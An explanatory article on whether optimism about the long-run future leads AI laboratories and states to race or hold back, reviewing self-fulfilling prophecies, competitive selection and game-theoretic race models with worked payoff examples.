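# Whether beliefs about the long-run future shape technology development choices

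## What is being claimed, and why it is disputed

Decisions about powerful technologies depend partly on what people expect of the distant future. A minister who funds a weapons programme, or an executive who sets the pace of an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, has some picture of the long-run trajectory, meaning the course of civilisation over many decades or longer rather than the outcome of one contest for a market or military lead. Scholars and people inside the AI companies disagree about whether such pictures change what anyone builds, or how fast. The disagreement matters most in practice when several companies or states are pursuing the same technology. Each then chooses between racing (developing as fast as possible to be first) and restraint (accepting slower development for the sake of safety or agreement).

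The claim is that hope about the long-run future favours restraint in developing technology. The head of an AI laboratory who expects advanced AI to make the world much richer, and expects people everywhere to share in the gains whichever company gets there first, would see coming second as only a disappointment, and so could readily accept six extra months of safety testing. The head of a competing laboratory with the same staff and computers, who expects the winner to take everything, would see the same delay as disastrous. A defence minister considering a new weapon faces a similar choice, with a neighbouring state as the rival. A more ambitious part of the claim is that expecting a shared future can help bring it about, because others who see a hopeful actor hold back may find it easier to hold back too.

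Laid end to end, the claim has four links:

1. The belief changes the value an actor places on winning, or changes what the actor expects rivals to do.
2. That change alters a development choice, such as a launch date, a budget or a signature on a treaty.
3. Rivals respond to the choice.
4. The outcome confirms or refutes the original belief.

Any of these links can fail even if the others hold. A person can expect a splendid future and still want to be first, because they believe that future depends on the right side winning. A laboratory head who comes to care less about winning still answers to investors, and a minister still answers to voters and generals. If one side holds back, its rivals may not notice, or may see a chance to get ahead. An outcome can also match a belief without being caused by it. A survey showing that hopeful people care less about national rivalry would therefore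 be evidence only about the first link.

### Three kinds of hope

"Optimism" covers beliefs with quite different effects on a race. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) separated optimism about solving the technical alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, from optimism about humanity's ability to decide collectively not to build an AI that might wipe it out. He credits the distinction to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. It carries over to other technologies as a distinction between hope about safety, the belief that the technology will turn out to be controllable and harmless, and hope about coordination, the belief that rivals can and will hold back together.

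A person can be optimistic about alignment but pessimistic about whether rivals will hold back. Häggström reads Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, as optimistic about alignment and extremely pessimistic about China ever choosing to hold back. Someone with both beliefs has little reason to wait, and Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness* recommended that the United States race ahead as fast as possible towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work. Häggström also points out that pessimism about alignment gives people more reason to work on collective restraint. Conversely, optimism about alignment on its own removes a reason for restraint, so a blanket claim that optimists race less is probably wrong.

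A separate belief, hope about sharing, is that those who do not win the contest will still do well afterwards. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued for something close to it since at least 2018, when he gave a talk called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He imagined humanity with a thousand times its present resources and suggested that fighting over them might then look silly, since cooperation would be a safer way to end up better off. A 2024 essay with the same title describes outcomes in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost no one is worse off, and adds that "changes in perceived options can change perceived interests". Expecting such resources can therefore change what a government thinks it wants, even before they exist.

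However, abundance does not determine how wealth is distributed. Winning still matters a great deal in a world a thousand times richer if one state owns nearly everything. Greater wealth also has opposing effects on the appeal of conflict. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Assadi quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who notes that it makes a neighbour more worth robbing but also makes the robber care less about each additional dollar. Garfinkel argues from empirical evidence that people become satiated quickly enough for conflict to become less appealing overall. Assadi cautions that this quick satiation is a feature of modern human psychology and may not last.

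### Overvaluing competition, and undervaluing it

Hope about sharing affects the prize gap, which is the difference in value to an actor between winning and losing a contest. Suppose a minister values the world after victory at 100 and the world after defeat at 20, so the prize gap is 80. If the world after defeat would really be worth 70 by the minister's own standards, the true gap is 30. A minister who breaks off a negotiation or accepts some risk of catastrophe because of the extra 50 points is overvaluing competition, which means acting on a prize gap larger than the true one.

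The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the minister expects a generous victor and scores defeat at 70, but the victor turns out to be brutal and defeat is worth 20, the country has undervalued competition. It may not survive to correct the mistake. Hope that the victor will share narrows the gap people see between winning and losing, and they act on that gap. Whether this makes their estimate more or less accurate depends on how the victor would actually behave.

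An actor overvalues winning if its estimate of the prize gap exceeds the true gap, and racing alone does not prove that it does. An actor can estimate the gap accurately and still race, because losing would be terrible and the rival is certain to press on. The true gap is also hard to establish, since nobody observes both the world in which they won and the world in which they lost. Experimenters know the gap in a laboratory game because they set the payoffs, but elsewhere any figure for it is itself a forecast. An observer can sometimes show that an actor is inconsistent, as when a company says it expects a shared future but takes risks that make sense only if losing would be a calamity.

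### Beliefs that make themselves true

The case for taking such beliefs seriously goes back to a sentence by the sociologist W. I. Thomas, known to sociologists as the Thomas theorem: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Robert K. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, used the story of a bank to show how this could happen. In 1932 the Last National Bank is flourishing, with much of its money readily available, when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. On a Wednesday depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and by the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent. Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false account of a situation that prompts behaviour that makes the account true.

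*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter on the concept, calls Merton's bank story a fictitious "parable" and notes that his main application was to racial discrimination. Merton also gave an example much closer to technology races, in which two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Their representatives grow estranged, each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war eventually helps to cause one.

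That is a self-fulfilling fear. Hope can work in a similar way, but its effect is more limited. Before the rumour, the bank was stable because its depositors believed it would keep its promises, so their confidence sustained itself just as their panic later did. But confidence cannot make an unsound bank sound, even though panic can ruin a sound one. Merton contrasted banks with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by predictions. Hope about coordination is like confidence in a bank, because it concerns what other people will do. Hope about safety is more like a prediction about the comet, because whether a machine is controllable depends mostly on the machine. Häggström makes the same distinction when arguing that pessimism can fulfil itself much more readily about restraint than about alignment. Hope about sharing falls somewhere between, because the winner chooses what to do after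 winning, but the loser's expectations do little to constrain that choice.

Merton also named the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that causes its own failure. A confident forecast that a technology will be harmless could become one if developers who believe it skip the work that would have made the technology harmless.

Merton also warned that self-fulfilling beliefs distort the evidence used to judge them. Someone who predicts a bank's collapse can cite the collapse as proof, even if the prediction helped cause it. Similarly, when a race follows years of predictions of one, the forecasters may have foreseen it or helped to start it, and the sequence of events fits both explanations equally well. Merton addressed this problem with a case in which the treatment of people changed. White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers from their unions on the ground that Black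 workers were strikebreakers. Exclusion left those workers few jobs except at firms whose employees were on strike. Where unions later admitted them, strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared. This change in admission let Merton tell cause from effect, and a test of hope's effects needs a comparable change in somebody's expectations or conduct.

Merton doubted that persuasion could produce such changes. He wrote that good will is a product of social forces and that educational campaigns alone shift it very slowly. So even if hope does favour restraint, it may be hard to instil deliberately.

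### What happens to those who hold back

An opposing tradition considers what happens to people who choose restraint when their rivals do not. The political scientist Allan Dafoe named one version of it "military–economic adaptationism" in 2015. He restated the argument in February 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, by which time he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. An old argument against technological determinism is that technology only opens a door and forces nobody through it. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

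According to this argument, many groups can ignore a new technology at first, but then one group uses it to gain an economic or military advantage. Eventually all the others must either adopt the technology or lose resources to that group. In this process, called competitive selection, states and firms that neglect economic or military strength lose ground to those that do not. It does not require anyone to hold a particular view of the long run. If a hopeful state holds back, the practices of states that pressed ahead still become widespread.

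Dafoe's main case is Japan. Dafoe says the Tokugawa shogunate, which ruled for more than two centuries, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place, paid them not to make guns, and let the technology lapse. Restraint was a real choice for the shogunate, but only until 1853, when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to open Japan to trade, and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn all of the West's industrial arts, and within decades it was fighting for control of Asia.

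Dafoe accepts that beliefs can matter, but says their apparent influence depends on the scale at which technology is studied. Historians and sociologists who study technology in detail find people with ideas making decisions that could have gone otherwise. Scholars who look across centuries find patterns that no one's decisions seem to explain. Dafoe compares this to a dispute about waves. Researchers who study wind or throw stones into ponds would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who has noticed that the water level follows the Moon, because each is right about something at a different scale. Dafoe also grants that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, and that in pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few people. Dafoe joined DeepMind partly for that last reason, to advise its leaders.

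The essay *No True Scotland* goes further in criticizing determinism. It collects cases in which premodern societies took surprisingly different technological paths, and argues that the technology tree has more viable branches than people naively assume. The essay leaves open how far these cases apply to the modern era, when societies are in much closer contact.

One part of Dafoe's argument is unexpectedly close to Merton's. Wars are rare, so in most years competition affects decisions because people anticipate a threat and act before it arrives, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel rather than crash a series of planes. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection. But a government that exaggerates the harm of defeat will race harder than competition requires, and one that underestimates it will fall behind. Since competitive pressure ordinarily affects decisions through beliefs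 about competition, there is room for overvaluation, and for hope to correct it, even if Dafoe is right about what happens over centuries.

### When competitive pressure could stop

Assadi asks what conditions would end that pressure. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The model for this is the spread of agriculture. Farming produced more food per unit of land than foraging, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers.

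Any of three conditions could prevent a repetition. A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that few people want. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a central authority. Assadi's small-scale example is the fishing community of Alanya, in Turkey, where in the 1970s the fishers limited licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the scheme themselves. The large-scale example is the international campaign against CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Finally, a strong defensive advantage would let a community ignore its competitors, as foragers on remote islands could before farmers learned to cross oceans. The sea also partly protected Tokugawa Japan.

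If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability has a floor:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who sets each factor at one half gets a floor of 12.5 per cent. For the floor to fall below 1 per cent, each factor must be about one fifth, which means having roughly 80 per cent confidence in each condition even after the preceding ones have failed. Assadi does not defend a particular figure. The formula leaves out human extinction and seizure of power by uncontrolled AI, which Assadi handles with a separate discount. It depends entirely on the premise of inevitability.

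Hope about coordination matters at this scale if it helps create a strong agreement or a world government. Otherwise it mainly affects which states fall behind. Agreement about the facts is not enough for coordination. Suppose two countries both judge that the first would win a war with 60 per cent probability. They could avoid the war by dividing the disputed resources accordingly, but the stronger country could make new demands once it had its share. Neither has misjudged anything, but they lack a commitment, an arrangement that makes a promised action likely even when breaking the promise would be advantageous.

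Many countries today seem to be counterexamples, because they keep up practices that appear to put them at a competitive disadvantage. Many restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary. Wealth far above subsistence lets countries make unprofitable choices, and technology now changes too quickly for competition to select the institutions that suit any one stage of it. If growth or invention slows, that selection may resume. A few decades of successful restraint would therefore not refute Dafoe, though they could still matter a great deal if the decisions made in that time are hard to reverse.

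### What evidence could settle

Researchers can use formal models to calculate how much the prize gap, or an actor's expectation of a rival, would have to change before a rational actor switched from racing to restraint. The beliefs are assumptions in these models, so the results cannot show that anyone holds them. Laboratory games use real people and payoffs that the experimenter controls. They are the best way to observe how rivals respond to one another, although the stakes are small.

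Experiments that show people a picture of the future come closest to Merton's trade-union test, because the researcher changes the belief from outside. However, the participants are seldom ministers, and they usually only answer questions. Surveys and savings data cover far more people, and savings involve people's own money. But the direction of causation is unclear in these data, because security and wealth may make people hopeful without that hope having any further effect.

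Historical research can study the ministers and generals who made the decisions. It can trace all four links through a single decision, and statistical work on past technology adoption can estimate how strongly competition selected. But there are few cases, and once the outcome is known, it is tempting to infer the beliefs from it. The record of AI developers and governments is the most direct evidence about the choices now at stake, but it is also the easiest for those involved to shape for an audience. A company can gain by describing a bright future for all while rushing its own work, and a company that wants public money can gain from a race narrative, which presents a technology as a contest that one side must win. A company's budgets and release dates are better evidence of what it believes than its speeches are.

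## Models of how much winning is worth

A small decision model shows how far an actor's estimate of the prize gap has to move before racing stops being the better choice. Imagine the head of an AI laboratory with one rival. Racing carries a 0.2 chance of disaster, and if disaster is avoided it gives the laboratory a 0.6 chance of finishing first. Restraint halves both figures, to a 0.1 chance of disaster and a 0.3 chance of finishing first. The head scores disaster at 0, winning at 100 and losing at L, and picks the option with the higher average score:

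score = (1 − chance of disaster) × (chance of winning × 100 + chance of losing × L)

If the head expects losers to get very little, say L = 10, racing scores 0.8 × (60 + 4) = 51.2 and restraint scores 0.9 × (30 + 7) = 33.3. The model treats the rival's behaviour as already included in the probabilities, since expectations about what rivals will do are a separate matter. The same sum gives different answers for different hopes:

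| What the laboratory head believes | Racing | Restraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losers get little (L = 10) | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Losers do well (L = 80) | 73.6 | 77.4 |
| Losers do well, and racing carries only a 0.1 chance of disaster | 82.8 | 77.4 |
| Losers do well, and winning is worth 1,000 | 506 | 320 |

Expecting the winner to share favours restraint. As L rises from 10 to 80, the head switches from racing to restraint when L is about 68. Optimism about safety can reverse this. With L still at 80, the head prefers racing again if racing's estimated chance of disaster is below about 16 per cent. The head also returns to racing if both options seem twice as safe as before, with risks of 0.1 for racing and 0.05 for restraint. Racing then scores 82.8 and restraint 81.7.

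A bigger prize also makes racing the better choice again if losers get none of the increase. But if the technology makes everyone ten times richer, so that winning is worth 1,000 and losing 800, restraint is still worth more than racing (774 against 736). Abundance alone therefore doesn't change the choice in this model. The choice depends on how much of the winner's prize the losers can expect, and with these probabilities restraint is better only if they can expect more than about 68 per cent of it.

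The first two rows of the table can also be used to measure the effect of overvaluation. Suppose losing is really worth 80 but the head believes it is worth 10. The head races and gets a true average of 73.6, when restraint would have given 77.4. The mistake loses 3.8 points by the head's own standards and doubles everyone else's chance of disaster. The opposite mistake is much worse for the head. A head who believes losing is worth 80 when it is really worth 10 chooses restraint and gives up 17.9 points.

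Because of that asymmetry, a head who thinks L is either 10 or 80 must be at least 82 per cent confident that it is 80 before restraint scores higher, so a vague hope that things will work out for the losers doesn't change the decision.

### What published models assume about losing

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let the loser's payoff vary with a number they called enmity. In their model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's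 success is as bad as a disaster. The laboratory head above had an enmity of 0.9 when L was 10 and 0.2 when L was 80.

The simplest case has n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e to the team, but only if the AI works, so the gain is ε × s × e/µ. The cost is the extra risk ε multiplied by 1/n, the chance that the team would have won anyway. Teams stop trimming when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

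s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if µ is at least e × n. With two teams and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is one half at an enmity of 1, one third at 0.75, and zero at 0.5.

Lowering enmity reduces the risk more when teams know more about each other's capabilities. With the same two teams, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and from 67 to 42 per cent if all capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Some of those measures would improve what losers actually receive, while others would improve only what they expect to receive. The model uses a single number for both. It also leaves out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's win.

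The second prize is more explicit in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from RAND, an American research organisation. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI receives A, and the other receives B, the gain from adopting a technology that its rival developed. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk. A country at the baseline pace has a chance x, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates.

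If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) in expectation and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. If c is larger, mutual restraint is stable too, because neither country gains by abandoning it. With A = 100, x = 0.3 and c = 10, restraint becomes stable when B rises above 50. Hope that the winner will share can thus turn an agreement that would collapse into one that could last. In this model, however, it never justifies holding back alone, because once a rival has accelerated, both countries lose c regardless, and any gap between A and B is a reason to accelerate as well.

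One side may hold back alone when the harm from a disaster depends on what that side does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans in nearly all economically relevant domains. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control of the system carries a penalty of C, which can be larger than the value of winning. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, while a pausing state that wins has no such risk.

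In the formulas, C measures how bad a state considers a catastrophe relative to how good it considers winning. For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure what building superintelligence requires, pausing becomes the best reply to a pausing rival once C reaches about 1.6 if the winner takes everything (W = 1), or about 0.8 if the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize (W = 0.7). The threshold for pausing while the rival races is much higher, at 8.9 if the winner takes everything and still 5.9 if the loser keeps 30 per cent.

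If one state is far enough ahead to win about 95 per cent of contests in which both make the same choice, it can pause whatever its rival does. The state behind will still race against a pausing leader unless it thinks catastrophe is at least 3.9 times as bad as winning is good, or 2.5 times if W is 0.7. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". The weaker state's expectations about defeat can therefore keep a race going when the stronger state is willing to pause, so hope that the winner will share matters most in the state that is likely to lose.

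### When restraint means that nobody wins

In all these models somebody eventually builds the technology, and restraint affects only how fast or how safely. If a ban holds, however, nobody builds it, so nobody loses. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this difference to defend restraint while accepting two assumptions from people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. One is that whoever builds it first gains a decisive military advantage. The other is that states care above all about survival, so being at an adversary's mercy is as bad as extinction (L = 0 in the laboratory model).

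They give an example in which building is the better choice under these assumptions. The United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 per cent. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds off, and it counts every outcome of that as a total loss. It therefore builds, because the 10 per cent risk is smaller than the 20 per cent risk.

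Katzke and Futerman reply that the same assumptions make a race much more dangerous than it is in the example. A rival that expects to be permanently overpowered has a motive to attack data centres before the project is finished. If progress were fast enough to outstrip every other military, there would be little time to work out how to control the system. The few people in charge of it would also gain the same overwhelming advantage over their own country. With these dangers included, they value mutual restraint at 10 for each side, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and holding back alone at 0. This ordering makes the game a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if confident enough that the other will. The numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on mutual restraint being worth more than racing alone, which advocates of racing dispute.

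*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works out where that ordering changes. If nobody builds, each side scores 0. A side that builds alone gets the value of winning, W, if its AI turns out to be controllable, and suffers the harm of doom, D, with probability p. Building while the other side holds off is attractive only if (1 − p) × W is larger than p × D, so the switch comes at

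p = W / (W + D)

If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10 per cent chance of it is enough to make a mutual ban stable, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. The loser's payoff does not appear in the formula because a side deciding whether to break a ban that its rival is keeping does not risk losing. Hope that the winner will share the gains therefore affects how fast or how carefully competitors build much more than whether a complete ban can be stable, though it still matters to a country that suspects its rival of cheating.

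In the opposite case, nobody can stop the technology from arriving, and even people who wish it would not arrive race to build it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the market splits into more firms, they put more of their resources into speed. Dziuda explains in an account from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that firms may keep racing even when the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

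A simple example shows how this can be rational. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing 0 and doom −400, with a 25 per cent chance of doom whoever gets there first. Being first is then worth 75 − 100 = −25 on average, and having a rival be first is worth −100. A firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to, it is 75 points better off being first than letting a rival be. An executive who calls the technology a bad bet for the world while hurrying to build it may therefore be consistent, and may even have the prize gap right. The firm would also gain from a rule that slowed everyone, which fits the researchers' observation that firms may support regulation because it relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety.

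### How large is the true gap?

The models take the loser's payoff as given, so the dispute is about what losing would really be like. Few past technology races had a lasting winner. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the races for electricity, cars and computers made some inventors and founders rich but did not change the overall balance of power, and every developed country now has all three technologies. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or does not. Alexander compares AI to the stealth bomber, of which a country a couple of years behind has a slightly worse version.

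Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply a similar argument to the claim that the first AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. AI capability may rise through many small levels, none of which is enough for domination over a rival one level behind. The leader might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15, and several things make such a lead hard to build and keep:

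- Catching up is easier than pushing ahead, partly because a laggard can train its own models on the outputs of the leader's.
- On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, they put AI companies at levels two to three in 2025, too low to stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model outright.
- A state that saw domination coming could sabotage the leading project, or bomb it.
- Military strength still depends heavily on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to manufacture.

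They put the argument into a table of payoffs. In the view they oppose, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers and racing alone to 3 because domination is doubtful. Racing alone is then worth no more than mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

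That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Racing and restraint both yield 3 against a rival that holds back, but racing yields 1 and restraint 0 against a rival that races, so a country with the slightest doubt about its rival should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rescue the argument by also claiming that racing makes a rival more likely to race. The argument would be stronger still if they had changed the loser's payoff in their table. They write that defeat would lose "much of its anticipated horror" if the winner could not dominate, yet they leave the payoff for holding back alone at 0. If that payoff were above 1, restraint would be the better reply to a racing rival, so the loser's payoff matters more to their case than the winner's payoff, which they did change.

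Alexander gives a second reason to expect a small gap, even if one side wins outright. If a controllable AI compressed thousands of years of progress into a few, the winner would have so much that dividing it would no longer be a pressing problem. He argues that any ruler who wasn't an outright sadist could let everyone else live extremely well while giving up almost nothing. This argument relies almost entirely on hope that the winner will share, and a loser who has misjudged the winner has no remedy.

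*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines a proposal for firms to promise by contract to give a large part of any extreme profits from AI to socially good causes. In a model of competition between firms, the promise leads them to develop AI more safely because each has less to lose if a competitor captures the market. The promise narrows the gap between winning and losing only if the winner keeps it.

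### The case for a large gap

People who favour racing reply that superintelligence would be the exception to this history. Aschenbrenner wrote that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." If the advantage is decisive and the winner does not share it, the prize gap really is large, and an actor who races because of it is not overvaluing winning. With L = 0, the laboratory head scores 48 for racing and 27 for restraint. Racing scores higher until its chance of disaster, assumed here to be 20 per cent, reaches 55 per cent.

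The critics accept the logic but say the advantage would be decisive only under demanding conditions. According to Katzke and Futerman, the leap in capability would have to be sudden, since rivals could match a gradual one or see the outcome coming and interfere, and the new system would have to be able to defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve the next generation of AI systems, could supply the sudden leap, and Alexander concedes that in that case the race would be real. But Alexander, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, objects that such speed would make it hard for the winner to keep control of what it had built, and a winner that lost control could not dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also call their own case inconclusive, since AI might improve a developer's defences enough to stop theft.

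The objection about control concerns how likely anyone is to enjoy the prize, and doesn't narrow the gap between victory and defeat for whoever keeps control. Its force depends on how much worse disaster is than defeat. When L is 0, the laboratory head scores disaster and defeat equally at 0, as a state concerned only with its own survival might. But if the head considers disaster more than 210 points worse than defeat, a little over twice the value of winning, restraint is the better choice even at the original risks. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme position of this kind during the development of the atomic bomb. Discussing the possibility that the first test would set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Someone who agrees with Compton can believe everything Aschenbrenner says about defeat and still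 refuse to race.

### What racing reveals about beliefs

Companies and governments are racing, but that doesn't show how much better winning is than losing. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what it is in their interest to do. If champions fill a hall and play chess, but all the prizes are for checkers, the event is in one important sense not a chess tournament. Grace mainly compares the AI race to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities pull is a poor reason to pull harder. Grace questions the value of winning, while the hope that the winner will share the gains concerns the value of losing. Either consideration can make racing a mistake for the people doing it.

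Knowing that a laboratory head races also isn't enough to tell which belief led to that choice. Three of the four laboratory heads in the table race. One thinks losers will be left with almost nothing, another thinks racing is as safe as waiting, and the third thinks the prize is enormous. An agreement to share the gains might persuade the first to wait, while the second would need evidence that racing is more dangerous. The agreement could persuade the third only if it gave losers a large part of the prize.

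Formal models take beliefs as inputs, so they cannot distinguish between these people. Abraham and colleagues assume both countries see the benefits and risks the same way. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states act on their perceptions, but they treat the harm from losing control as an objective quantity and leave differing beliefs about it to future work.

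## Models and laboratory games of what rivals expect from each other

In the model of the laboratory head's decision, the rival's behaviour was fixed. In a real contest the rival is making the same calculation, so each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. These expectations can be self-fulfilling even if both sides know exactly what winning and losing are worth.

### Two stable outcomes

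Suppose two laboratories each choose between racing and restraint, and score the results like this:

| One laboratory's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both rivals do best if both hold back, so the game is a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters, who catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing.

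If a laboratory believes its rival will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff is 4q from restraint and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, from racing. Restraint is therefore the better choice when q is above 2/3. At 75 per cent confidence, the expected payoff is 3 from restraint and 2.75 from racing, while at 60 per cent it is 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing.

Expectations in this game can be self-fulfilling. Suppose both laboratories are 75 per cent confident that the other will hold back, so both hold back. One then hears a rumour that the other has secretly begun a huge training run. Its confidence drops to 60 per cent, and it starts to race. The other notices, loses confidence and races too. Each now scores 2 instead of 4, although the payoffs have not changed.

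Rising confidence can also stop a race, but only if it crosses the threshold. If confidence rises from 20 to 50 per cent on both sides, both still race, and an observer would see no effect. If it rises from 60 to 70 per cent, both stop racing.

A laboratory may race even when it is certain that its rival would prefer joint restraint. If it sees a 40 per cent chance that the rival distrusts it enough to race anyway, it is only 60 per cent confident that the rival will hold back, so it races and proves the distrust right. For both to hold back, each must therefore be hopeful itself and have some reason to think that the other is hopeful and knows the hope is mutual.

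### Why suspicion spreads between states

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied the stag hunt to states. Each state most prefers mutual disarmament, followed by being armed while others are disarmed, then an arms race, and finally being disarmed alone. Jervis adds that voicing suspicion is dangerous, because a hunter who wonders aloud whether the others are reliable makes them fear that this hunter will leave, and so makes them more likely to leave first.

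People can also end up in a race because they never consider that both sides might hold back. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a British army memorandum on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. He compared the cases where only Britain built, only Russia built, and both built, and concluded that building was better on balance. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentioned the case in which neither side built. Leaving out that case removes the 4 from the table above, and racing then looks better whatever the rival does.

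States also face a problem that the hunters don't, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could threaten any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British called it an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were half right, because the German navy was directed against Britain, but they often overlooked that the British fleet could already threaten German trade and colonies. A laboratory that buys extra computers in case a rival cheats has the same problem, because the rival sees the computers but not the reason for buying them.

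The payoffs determine how much suspicion a truce can survive. In any stag hunt the confidence needed for restraint is

(both racing − restraining alone) ÷ [(both racing − restraining alone) + (both restraining − racing alone)]

which here is 2 ÷ (2 + 1). Moving any one of the four payoffs by a single point in favour of restraint lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. Jervis gives most weight to the cost of being exploited. A hunter who will starve without food today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what others do, and need not match every new weapon. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the American margin of safety was large enough for the country to survive a Soviet lead. The programme's advocates thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all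 but certain."

Hope about sharing therefore changes how much a side wants to win and also reduces the trust that restraint requires. If restraining alone were worth 2 instead of 0, a laboratory would do at least as well by holding back, no matter what its rival did. Jervis describes a real proposal of this kind from Rhodesia, where most white residents would stay if most others did, but each wanted to be among the first to leave if there was a rush. Guaranteeing fair payment for the property of those who left would make it less costly to be last, and so make people more likely to stay.

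Safety gained by becoming much stronger than everyone else does not have this effect, because the strong state can then exploit others, which gives them a reason to arm. In Jervis's view, a state is in the best position when it would not suffer greatly if others cheated but would suffer heavily if cooperation collapsed altogether.

### When trust in a single round is not enough

If the payoff of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 3q, which is more than 4q for every possible q. Even a laboratory that is certain its rival will hold back gets 5 by racing and only 4 by restraint. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and no belief about the rival's choice in a single round can justify restraint.

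Repetition can change that. Suppose the two sides play round after round with no fixed end, and each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A side that races first gains 1 point in that round (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 points in every later round (2 instead of 4). Let δ be the weight a side gives each round relative to the one before it. The later losses then add up to 2δ/(1 − δ), which at least cancels the immediate gain of 1 if δ is 1/3 or more, so racing first brings no advantage.

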